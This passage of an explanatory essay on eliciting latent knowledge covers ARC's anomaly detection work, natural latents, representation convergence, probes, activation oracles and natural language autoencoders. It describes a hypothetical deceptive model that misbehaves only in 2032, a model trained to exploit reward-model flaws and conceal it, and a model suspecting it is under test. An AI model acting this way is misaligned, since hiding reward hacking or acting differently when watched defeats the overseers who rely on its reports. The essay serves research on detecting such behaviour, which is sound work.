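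The method looks for unusual processing, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. A model may process a strange input in the usual way, or an ordinary-looking input in a strange way. Researchers could test the difference in a Game of Life grid with two sensors 50 cells apart both horizontally and vertically. In every training example where the second sensor registers a live cell 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled from one to the other. The task is to recognize cases where two separate gliders happen to produce the same timing.

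Real behaviour will usually have several causes, and a few may be bad even in carefully chosen training data. Suppose three mechanisms account for 70, 29.5 and 0.5 per cent of the cases where the diamond looks safe. The researchers believe that tampering and other bad mechanisms account for at most 1 per cent, but they can't tell which mechanisms these are. Any set that accounts for at least 99 per cent could therefore contain all the good mechanisms and no bad ones. The two larger mechanisms form such a set, since they account for 99.5 per cent. If a new forecast depends entirely on the smallest mechanism, that set explains none of it, and the test rejects the plan.

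This caution can lead to false alarms. If a billion equally common mechanisms keep objects in place and the limit for bad ones is one in a billion, a forecast that depends on any single mechanism looks as suspicious as tampering. The Alignment Research Center expects such errors to be manageable, but it takes a different kind of false alarm more seriously. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the training episodes, a clever new trap for thieves would also keep the diamond on camera for an unusual reason, so the test might reject the plans that the owner built the system to find.

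ARC's tentative answer uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When no thief comes, or when a trap stops one, both sensors read normally because the diamond is safe. When a thief tampers with both, they still read normally, but not because the diamond is safe. Researchers could therefore test whether the sensors agree for the usual reason, regardless of what kept the diamond safe. Tampering would fail this test even though a successful trap would pass. The idea depends on the details of how explanations work, so ARC set it aside until it had a better definition of an explanation.

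### Explanations without proof

ARC doesn't expect to prove that a complex model will behave in a certain way, so it wants to formalize the weaker arguments that mathematicians use when they have no proof. In these arguments, mathematicians presume that quantities are unrelated until someone finds a connection. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* sets out this problem, and Filan (2023) discusses the paper in an interview with ARC's Mark Xu. ARC hoped that a solution would let it define a mechanistic anomaly mathematically.

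Mike Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the approach with prime numbers. Each whole number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose a researcher checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 even cases and 480 odd ones, for a total score of 40. With ordinary sampling, the researcher divides 40 by 1,000 and gets 0.04. Winer's alternative starts by presuming that even and odd cases are equally common and that the scores are independent of one another. The unchecked numbers are then expected to add zero to the total, so the researcher divides 40 by 2³⁰ and gets about 0.00000004.

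ARC calls such an estimator "mechanistic", though Winer admits that the term has no clear definition. Roughly, the estimator must never rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. This matters if a model behaves well whenever people test it but badly in rare circumstances. The presumption of independence may be wrong. ARC is betting that whenever it fails badly, some structure explains the failure, and researchers can add that structure to the estimator.

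To apply this to the vault, researchers would have to define what counts as an explanation, find explanations for the behaviour that matters, and check whether they apply to a particular forecast. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identifies finding explanations as the main technical risk, because there is no simple reason to think it is feasible.

Early experiments didn't show a clear advantage for looking inside a model. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Repeated sampling would probably miss such rare behaviour, so his team compared methods for estimating how often small transformers, with one to four layers, produce rare outputs. A method that used the models' internals did better than simple sampling, but more sophisticated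 methods that used only inputs and outputs did better still.

ARC then moved to simpler models and a more concrete goal. According to its *Competing with sampling*, ARC reorganized its work in 2025 around outperforming random sampling at estimating what neural networks do. ARC conjectures that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks with that architecture. It calls this the matching sampling principle. By 2026 ARC had an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network, more efficiently than sampling does. It also started a contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on its methods.

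The result holds on average over networks with random weights. But a trained predictor's weights are far from random, and the vault's owner needs to understand the structure that training put into them.

### The obstacles, and ARC's forecasts

A trained network might contain structure that nobody can recover from its weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of the code reveals anything beyond what the program does. If training could produce a network like that, studying the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC plans to watch the network throughout training and record new structure as it appears. But Winer says ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of identifying structure and using it to improve an estimate. He would regard continued failure to find good examples as "a huge red flag".

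David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, discussed several obstacles in a series of posts in 2025. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he notes that it is always somewhat unclear what counts as a good enough explanation of a model's behaviour, which is why ARC tied its work to detecting anomalies and estimating rare outputs. A comment on another of his posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, raises a further difficulty. Gradient descent has to determine what a network stores as basic facts and what it works out from them. A method for finding explanations would have to do something similar, but it would also have to reliably reveal any scheming by the model, which gradient descent doesn't have to do.

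Progress on estimation has not brought mechanistic anomaly detection much closer. Winer writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, that he can't explain how it would work, and that he doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold while they try to understand why models perform well. This leaves the central step undefined for the vault's owner. She needs to know whether a particular forecast has the usual cause, which she couldn't learn from a better estimate of a network's average behaviour.

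Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about the near future in their report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Christiano gave a 50 per cent chance that worst-case ELK was solvable and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture. He and his colleagues expected to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem was hard. They thought that several of their techniques dealt with the simplest version of the counterexample, and they were no longer sure that there was any fundamental difficulty.

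By the end of 2022 ARC had a new formulation of the problem but no solution. The formulation could count as major progress because it changed almost everything ARC worked on, though it still lacked a precise statement in 2026. This doesn't make 25 per cent a bad forecast, since an event with that probability usually doesn't happen. The 50 per cent forecast remains unresolved. A counterexample to one penalty doesn't show that every penalty must fail, and neither does the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues, which assumes an indifference that a successful penalty would remove.

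Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, including the behaviour of a model with trillions of parameters, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding such an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, to which he gives less than even odds. People have explained the phenomena they found by hand, and he hopes that gradient descent could likewise find explanations for the behaviour it produced.

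Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10 per cent. This can't be compared directly with the earlier 50 per cent, which was the chance that a solution exists. To succeed, ARC would have to find explanations automatically and efficiently for models trained on real data, before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Christiano believes that good explanations would also help developers define a training loss in terms of what causes an observation, which is what the vault needs. But ARC has spent little time on this recently, because he expects the main difficulty to be finding explanations at all. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

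## How far trained models share human concepts

Penalties, debate and anomaly detection all address a mismatch between human and model concepts that might not exist in trained models. If a predictor already represents diamonds and robbers much as people do, a reporter trained on easy questions may simply learn to read those representations.

### Two expectations

Some people expect ordinary training on questions people can answer to produce the correct translation, the direct translator, by default. Learning works in practice because the real world is regular, even though the "no free lunch" theorems prove that no learning method beats any other on average over every possible world. By analogy, the rival translations might be mostly a theoretical problem. If so, separately trained models should learn concepts similar to each other's and to people's, and the similarity to people's concepts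 should grow as models improve. A simple readout of a concept should also keep working in unfamiliar cases.

Others expect models' concepts to become less like human ones as the models become more capable. Human concepts suit human senses and memories, and a system with far more data and computation might do better with different ones. Christiano and colleagues' conjecture about messy mismatches is a version of this view. If the view is right, researchers should find human concepts more easily in mediocre systems than in the best ones, and people should struggle to learn the concepts that the best ones rely on.

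A model could also keep every human concept and add many of its own. The vault's owner would then need the diamond's presence to be one of the concepts the model kept, and would need the reporter to use that concept.

### Variables that every good model must contain

Wentworth, who described the pointers problem, has since looked for concepts that any two good models must share. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who each explain the same two observations, X₁ and X₂, with a hidden variable of their own. The observations might be two patches of a photograph. Three conditions matter:

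- Agreement on observables: Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: in each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other given the hidden variable.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine the hidden variable, and so is X₂ alone.

A variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two reasoners satisfy agreement and that both hidden variables satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice can be certain her variable is a function of whatever variable Bob uses if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

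The proof uses mediation, which means that any information X₁ and X₂ share must pass through Bob's variable. If Alice can read her variable from either observation, it is part of what X₁ and X₂ share, so Bob's variable determines it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For his variable to determine Alice's in both cases, hers must be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

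The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Someone can work it out from any large enough chunk of the gas, and once they know it, the molecules in one chunk give no further information about those in a distant one. Bob's model must therefore contain the temperature in some form, even if he has no word for it. This is a more precise version of Wentworth's earlier remark that an alien could discover trees because examining one tree gives an observer some information about the others.

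The theorem tolerates small errors, but natural latents do not always exist, even approximately. The theorem also requires agreement about the observations, and a superhuman predictor and the vault's owner disagree about what the camera will show after an attack she doesn't understand. They may agree about ordinary scenes, where the theorem could still apply.

The earlier example, where u is the diamond's presence and v is tampering, shows what this would guarantee. If the observations are two frames of video, the exact natural latent is "u or v", the rule for when the camera shows a diamond. Either frame reveals its value, and that value determines what both frames show. The diamond's presence is not an exact natural latent, because a frame that shows a diamond doesn't prove that u is true. The variable guaranteed to translate is therefore "u or v", which is what a trusting viewer would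 report.

The diamond's presence comes close. With the earlier probabilities of 90 per cent for u and 5 per cent for v, the average uncertainty about u falls from about 0.47 bits to 0.045 once someone has seen a frame. It falls this low because u differs from "u or v" only when a theft succeeds, which happens in 0.5 per cent of cases. A guarantee about average uncertainty can therefore hold even if the translation fails in every successful theft.

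### Do models converge?

Wentworth and Lorell think shared concepts are largely the default in practice. Children can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things that words could refer to. For AI systems, they cite the "platonic representation hypothesis", which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even when one network is trained on images and another on text, which suggests the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

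*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming and extends the claim to the human brain, but reports no consensus on what the representations converge to. Others dispute how much of the measured similarity is real, and the results depend heavily on the measure. One common measure takes a set of inputs, finds each input's nearest neighbours in both models, and counts how many neighbours the models share. Another, centered kernel alignment, compares how similar every pair of inputs is in one model with how similar the same pair is in the other.

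Suppose one model places pictures of a cat, a dog and a lorry at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 3. Every picture has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the first measure gives a perfect score. But the lorry is nine times as far from the dog as the cat is in the first model, and only twice as far in the second.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues examined whether larger models might get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. Scores can rise with model size alone, and searching many layers for the best match can raise them further. To correct for this, the researchers compared the real scores with scores from randomly shuffled data. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction largely removed the upward trend with size for global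 measures such as centered kernel alignment, but the trend remained clear for shared neighbours. The models matched more closely on which inputs were neighbours than on how far apart those inputs were.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that the global trend may disappear because of how the correction treats the maximum score over many layers, and they consider global convergence an open question.

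*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that some of the alignment may reflect chance correlations. It suggests a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations. This version would be little help to the vault's owner, because two predictors could match completely on everything that affects the camera and it could still be unclear which of their variables she means by "diamond". Shared neighbours could even mislead her, since every model might place footage of a good fake next to footage of the real diamond.

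The SmartVault's predictor also forecasts the effects of actions, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that convergence in such models remains largely unexplored. Agreement between models is also only indirect evidence about people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a more direct test. If greater size and competence lead models to represent reality as brains do, the same factors should make the models' activity more like brain activity. Such a match would support convergence with people, but someone would still have to find the predictor's variable for the diamond.

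### Looking for human categories inside a model

Before ARC wrote about ELK, researchers had begun to ask whether language models have their own categories. The usual method, called probing, trains a small classifier to recover a human category from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Such a classifier can succeed even if the category isn't important in the model's computation. *Asking without Telling* (Michael, Botha and Tenney, 2020) therefore gave its classifier only yes-or-no labels, such as whether a phrase named an entity. The classifier could sort the positive cases into up to 32 classes of its own, which the paper compared with the standard types.

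A study of ELMo and BERT, two early language models, found that ELMo's classes separated people from other entities, whereas BERT's grouped people with countries and nationalities. Both models grouped numbers up to about seven with words such as "third" and kept larger numbers separate. In one set of tests on a large version of BERT, the classes scored 0.48 for agreement with the standard entity types, where 1 is perfect. Putting everything in a single class scored 0.23, and a classifier trained on the standard types scored 0.87. BERT therefore contained much of the information needed for the human categories, even where its own groupings differed from them. Labelled examples can bridge such a mismatch when people can supply them.

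Chess provides evidence from stronger systems. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from its activations. This supports the expectation that trained models share human concepts, since nothing in AlphaZero's training rewarded it for using them.

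In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues probed a 270-million-parameter model that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They looked for six concepts, such as control of the centre. Their probes were up to 85 per cent accurate in the early layers, but typically only 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the representations the model uses to win games diverge from human thinking.

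But this experiment compares the layers of one model, not weaker models with stronger ones. The later layers have to select a move, so they may discard or re-encode information that the model has already used. Lomasov and colleagues also tested the model on Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions, and found that probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate there. For knight outposts, the accuracy of one method fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent. This is a reason to be cautious about probe readouts in unfamiliar cases. It isn't evidence that models' concepts become stranger as the models become more capable, because this model plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess.

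### Why a list of features may not be unique

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require researchers to know in advance which concepts to look for. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, from the model's activations, and rebuilds each activation by adding up a few of them. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one of the model's concepts.

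The dictionary need not be unique. Suppose a model represents "red" as (1, 0) and "round" as (0, 1). One dictionary contains these two directions, and a larger one also contains (1, 1). Both can reconstruct the activation for a red ball exactly, but the larger one needs only one feature, "red and round", instead of two. A preference for fewer active features therefore favours the larger dictionary, but this doesn't show that "red and round" is a basic concept for the model. In the vault, a dictionary could similarly merge the diamond's presence and successful tampering into a single feature for "looks safe".

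Features may also leave part of an activation unexplained. If the activation is (1, 1, 0.2) and no feature covers the third number, the features miss only about 2 per cent of its squared length. That would be a good reconstruction by most standards, but it would be useless to the owner if the third number recorded the memory access that froze her camera.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

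People might be able to learn a model's unfamiliar concepts even if nobody can name them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with some of the world's best chess players. They looked for knowledge that AlphaZero had and people lacked, and represented each concept as a vector in the network's activations, which assumes that the network represents concepts linearly.

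AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the line it preferred with worse lines it had considered, some of which branched off a move or two later. If a concept motivates the preferred line, it should be more strongly present there. They therefore searched for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values for which, at each step t,

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

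In this condition, z⁺ₜ is the activation in the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is the activation in a worse one. Keeping the sum small makes most entries in v zero. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. To find concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training, they used positions where two versions of it, 75 Elo rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

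Most of the resulting vectors were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. For the first filter, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero, the "student", that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's test positions. They trained the student on other positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it improved. Students learned concepts faster from these positions than from random ones in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the vectors.

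The second filter tested for novelty. It kept a vector only if directions taken from AlphaZero's games could rebuild it better than directions taken from grandmasters' games, and it removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining vectors. Of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

All four participants were current or former world champions. Each first attempted a set of puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, then attempted new puzzles that used the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated or described the concept in words. Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

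| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The fourth grandmaster's published gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16 better than the printed 7 of 15. With either figure, the group's total rose from a quarter of the puzzles to just under half.

In a puzzle illustrating one of the concepts the grandmasters had to learn, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero took two moves to reach the same square, first using the bishop to provoke a pawn advance. The advance weakened Black's king, which later made a queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

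Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because so few people took part. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because if each concept counts as one observation, changes with this pattern must have a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still encouraging but less decisive than the published figure suggests.

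The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may have improved because they learned to look for surprising moves in general. This is less likely because experienced players already look for such moves, but it's still possible. The later puzzles may also have been easier.

The results suggest that people can learn some of a superhuman system's ideas from examples, without anyone translating them into words. The ideas were not very alien, though, since they combined familiar elements in ways that ordinary chess principles discourage. Schut and colleagues suspect that people and AlphaZero differ mainly in which ideas they consider relevant to a position. They also filtered for concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could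 never learn.

Teaching by example would not be enough for the vault's owner. With practice, she might learn to predict when unit 4,017 in her predictor will be high, as the grandmasters learned to predict AlphaZero's moves. She still wouldn't know whether the unit stands for the diamond or for a convincing picture of one. A chess player doesn't have this problem, because the whole board is visible and the goal is to win.

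### What a language model can readily put into words

Language models have words for most human concepts, so researchers can measure how much of a model's internal activity is in a form the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues did this mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which direction in the activations makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. They averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts to separate what the model could say in general from what it was about to say in one context.

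Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once, so Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt each activation from a small number of them, typically no more than 25. The part they could rebuild this way, which they call verbalizable, never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, though the share depended on the layer.

The verbalizable part of a model's activations is small but has a large effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, researchers recorded the model's activation when asked about a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Typically only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the result was verbalizable. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it, and changed its activations before it answered. When they swapped in the verbalizable part for a different item, that item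 reached the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for an equally strong swap of the remainder.

Variance measures how much the activations vary, not how much computation or knowledge they contain, so it does not follow that over 90 per cent of the model's thinking is alien. In the experiment with concepts, the remaining 93 per cent or so of the variance also belonged to representations of things with ordinary names. Some of what lies outside the verbalizable part is probably routine processing, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares to the brain circuits that adjust posture. The method also misses concepts that take more than one token to name.

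A model can use information without having it ready to report. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue a passage in the past tense, it did so correctly, but the word "past" wasn't among the strongest verbalizable directions. The word did appear there when they asked when the events took place. This gives reason to hope that asking a question will draw out what a model knows. But people often describe tense in the text that models learn from, and nobody has described the transistor effect. The method also can't show how many unnamed concepts a model uses, because all its directions correspond to existing tokens.

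### Why shared concepts may not produce honest answers

Shared concepts would not rule out a human simulator. What people will believe is as much a human concept as a diamond is, so convergence could make both easy for a reporter to read. An argument that reporters translate by default therefore also has to explain why a reporter would learn to report whether the diamond is there rather than what people will believe about it.

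None of these studies has tracked the same concepts through a series of increasingly capable models and compared them with people's. Tests of the platonic hypothesis do look at increasingly capable models but mostly compare them with one another, and the AlphaZero study compares people with only one system. A better test would train a reporter for each model in such a series on questions that people can answer, then ask it about facts that the experimenters know but the labelers would get wrong. If translation happens by default, the reporters should keep giving the true answers as the models improve. If the models' concepts become less like people's, the reporters should increasingly give the answers the labelers would have given.

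## Tools that read a model's activations, and how their answers are checked

Researchers already build simple reporters for existing language models by recording a model's activations and training a second system to turn them into an answer. To check the answer, they need another source for the truth, and their choice of source limits what the check can establish.

### Probes, and a search without labels

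The simplest of these reporters is a linear probe. Researchers run a model on statements they have labelled true or false and record the activations h from one layer for each statement. The probe then computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products, b shifts the total, and σ converts the result into a probability, p. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones.

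ARC's human simulator contains a model of a person. A probe is far too small to contain one, but if the network already represents what people will believe, the probe can read that.

In 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, a way to train a probe largely without labels. Each question becomes a pair of prompts, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". The probe gives each a probability of being correct, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimizes the average of

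(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to one, as they should. The second penalizes uncertainty, so a probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 even though its probabilities are perfectly consistent.

Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the loss unchanged, so researchers still need some labels to decide which is which. In 2023 Roger found that some probes with random weights scored well after this step, without any training.

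Critics also pointed out in 2023 that any yes-or-no property satisfies the same loss if it holds for exactly one prompt in each pair. A person's opinion is such a property, because someone who believes the diamond is safe also rejects the claim that it is gone. In the earlier vault example, the overseer put the chance of a theft at one in 900, while the predictor gave the diamond a 5 per cent chance of being in the room. The loss for this question is about 0.0000012 with the overseer's probabilities and 0.0025 with the predictor's. The search would therefore favour the human simulator here, because the overseer, though wrong, is more confident than the predictor.

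### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) compared contrast-consistent search with probes trained on labels. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. These models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In addition problems that mentioned Bob, for example, the model learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

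A probe trained on Alice's questions could learn to report either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. These are the same on Alice's questions but differ on Bob's, so testing the probe on Bob's questions shows which it has learned. To imitate questions too hard for people to label, the researchers also trained probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

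They measured each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers the probe had closed:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained to copy Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on Alice's correct answers. The best method, a probe trained on labelled pairs of prompts, recovered 89 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling when trained on Alice's questions and tested on Bob's. In the harder test, trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75 per cent, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

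Contrast-consistent search recovered 54 per cent in the harder test when it trained on the same easy questions, but only 15 per cent when it trained on all the questions, as its designers intended. It was also sensitive to wording. On one model, varying the phrasing of the questions reduced its recovery from 67 per cent to about zero, while the best method still recovered 83 per cent. However, it rarely learned to copy the model's output, whereas probes trained with labels sometimes did in the later layers. The success of those probes therefore depended on choosing a suitable layer.

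A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own questions recovered 98 per cent of the gap, so the truth was available in the activations even where the other probes missed it. The shortfall in the harder test therefore came mostly from training on Alice's easy questions, which gave the probe a slightly wrong direction.

Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far new questions departed from the usual pattern. The method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, without using any examples from Bob. It did worse on three sets of questions where the models hadn't learned Bob's errors well, which suggests that it detected more than his name.

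Researchers can use held-out labels, which they keep back from training, to rule out any reporter whose answers don't match them. In this experiment, the labels ruled out a reporter that copies Bob. Researchers could label even Bob's hardest questions, because the questions concerned sums, cities and other things people can check. Held-out labels can't rule out a reporter that goes wrong only where nobody has a correct label.

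### Readers that answer in words

A probe answers only the question it was trained on. LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a language model to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such readers on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle is a copy of the model it reads, fine-tuned with a small set of extra weights. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, researchers add an activation v from the target model to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

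h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The training data had about a million examples. Some were questions about the target's instructions, such as what tone to use. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that produced the activations. Any text can supply examples of the last kind, because the neighbouring words are the correct answer.

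An oracle can do well on such tasks without learning much about what the target model knows. It may reconstruct the text from the activations and then answer from that, as an outside reader could. Researchers call this text inversion, and it closely resembles what the human simulator does with the forecast footage.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested the oracles on secrets that didn't appear in the text. They used 20 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. With models that followed hidden instructions, its accuracy was 59 per cent, against 52 per cent.

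In another test, they fine-tuned models on facts about fictional people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. The oracle correctly named attributes such as the person's favourite food about 14 per cent of the time for the open models, and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5.

Testing an oracle on a known secret rules out text inversion if the secret cannot be inferred from the prompt. These oracles were copies of the models before fine-tuning, so their own weights did not contain the secrets, and they must have obtained at least some information from the activations. But the oracle already knew the word "moon" and only had to recognize it in another model.

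Oracles also give made-up answers. Karvonen and colleagues did not train theirs to express uncertainty, and warn that it often guesses. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the problem with better questions, activations from five layers and text written by the target model. A score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent after an initial setback, but they call the gains in capability marginal.

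The researchers also asked for the same secret word ten times. Single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers accepted an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, 94.3 per cent of accepted answers were right, but only 19.4 per cent of the items had an accepted answer. This filter works on errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If a reader consistently mistook a picture of a diamond for the real thing, its wrong answer would pass the filter.

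Negative answers need particular care, because an oracle may fail to report tampering that the predictor represents clearly. On one task, an oracle had an accuracy of 50 per cent because it tended to say "no" whatever the question. The relative probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" still separated the cases where "yes" was correct from those where "no" was correct, with an AUROC of 0.83. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between the information in an activation and an oracle's ability to put it into words.

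### Descriptions that another model can turn back into activations

Oracles need training questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by using two models. One writes a description z of an activation h, and the other tries to reconstruct h from z alone, producing ĥ. Both models first learn from summaries of text. They then train together to minimize the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², so nobody has to supply a correct description of the activation. The trained systems account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

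A description can be useful for rebuilding an activation and still contain false statements. For one passage about Korean history, the system named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such errors were common, and their rate stayed roughly constant during training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true. These findings come from claims about the input text, which researchers could check. They couldn't check claims about the model's thoughts in the same way.

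A description may also omit the fact people need. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the first model could copy out the input and leave the second to recompute the activation from it. They found some copying, but it didn't dominate. In the vault, a description might list the actions in a plan without mentioning the diamond. The second model could use those actions to rebuild the activation accurately, including the part that represents the theft, and the owner still wouldn't learn about the theft from the description.

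When researchers don't know what the target model believes, they can change something that should affect the belief and see whether the tool's descriptions change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to study whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and usually less often when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. This is evidence that the tool detects the suspicion, but it doesn't show how strong the suspicion is. In one evaluation, the model openly mentioned a test more often than the tool's descriptions did.

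### What interventions establish

Researchers can also edit a description and feed the result back into the model. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced rabbits with mice throughout the description, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

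In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions promised a reward for an even one. The model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit included no instruction to choose odd numbers, so it probably changed the model's choice by changing what the model represented about the reward.

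A successful intervention shows that the described feature affects the model's behaviour, but not what the feature stands for in the world. In the constructed debate about the vault, changing either of two units could remove the diamond from a forecast, though only one unit tracked the real diamond. Researchers can learn more if they can intervene in the room as well as in the network, but only about situations they know how to stage.

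Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their tool by auditing a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose secret they already knew. The model was first trained on text about an invented academic paper on flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. It then learned to exploit these flaws and conceal that it was doing so. AI auditors using the tool could discover this without access to the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

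This audit provides weaker evidence about reading activations than the oracle tests do. The system that wrote the descriptions began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented paper. When it named the paper, it could have used that knowledge as well as the activation. Starting with a copy from before the special training would separate these explanations.

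### When a flexible reader supplies the answer itself

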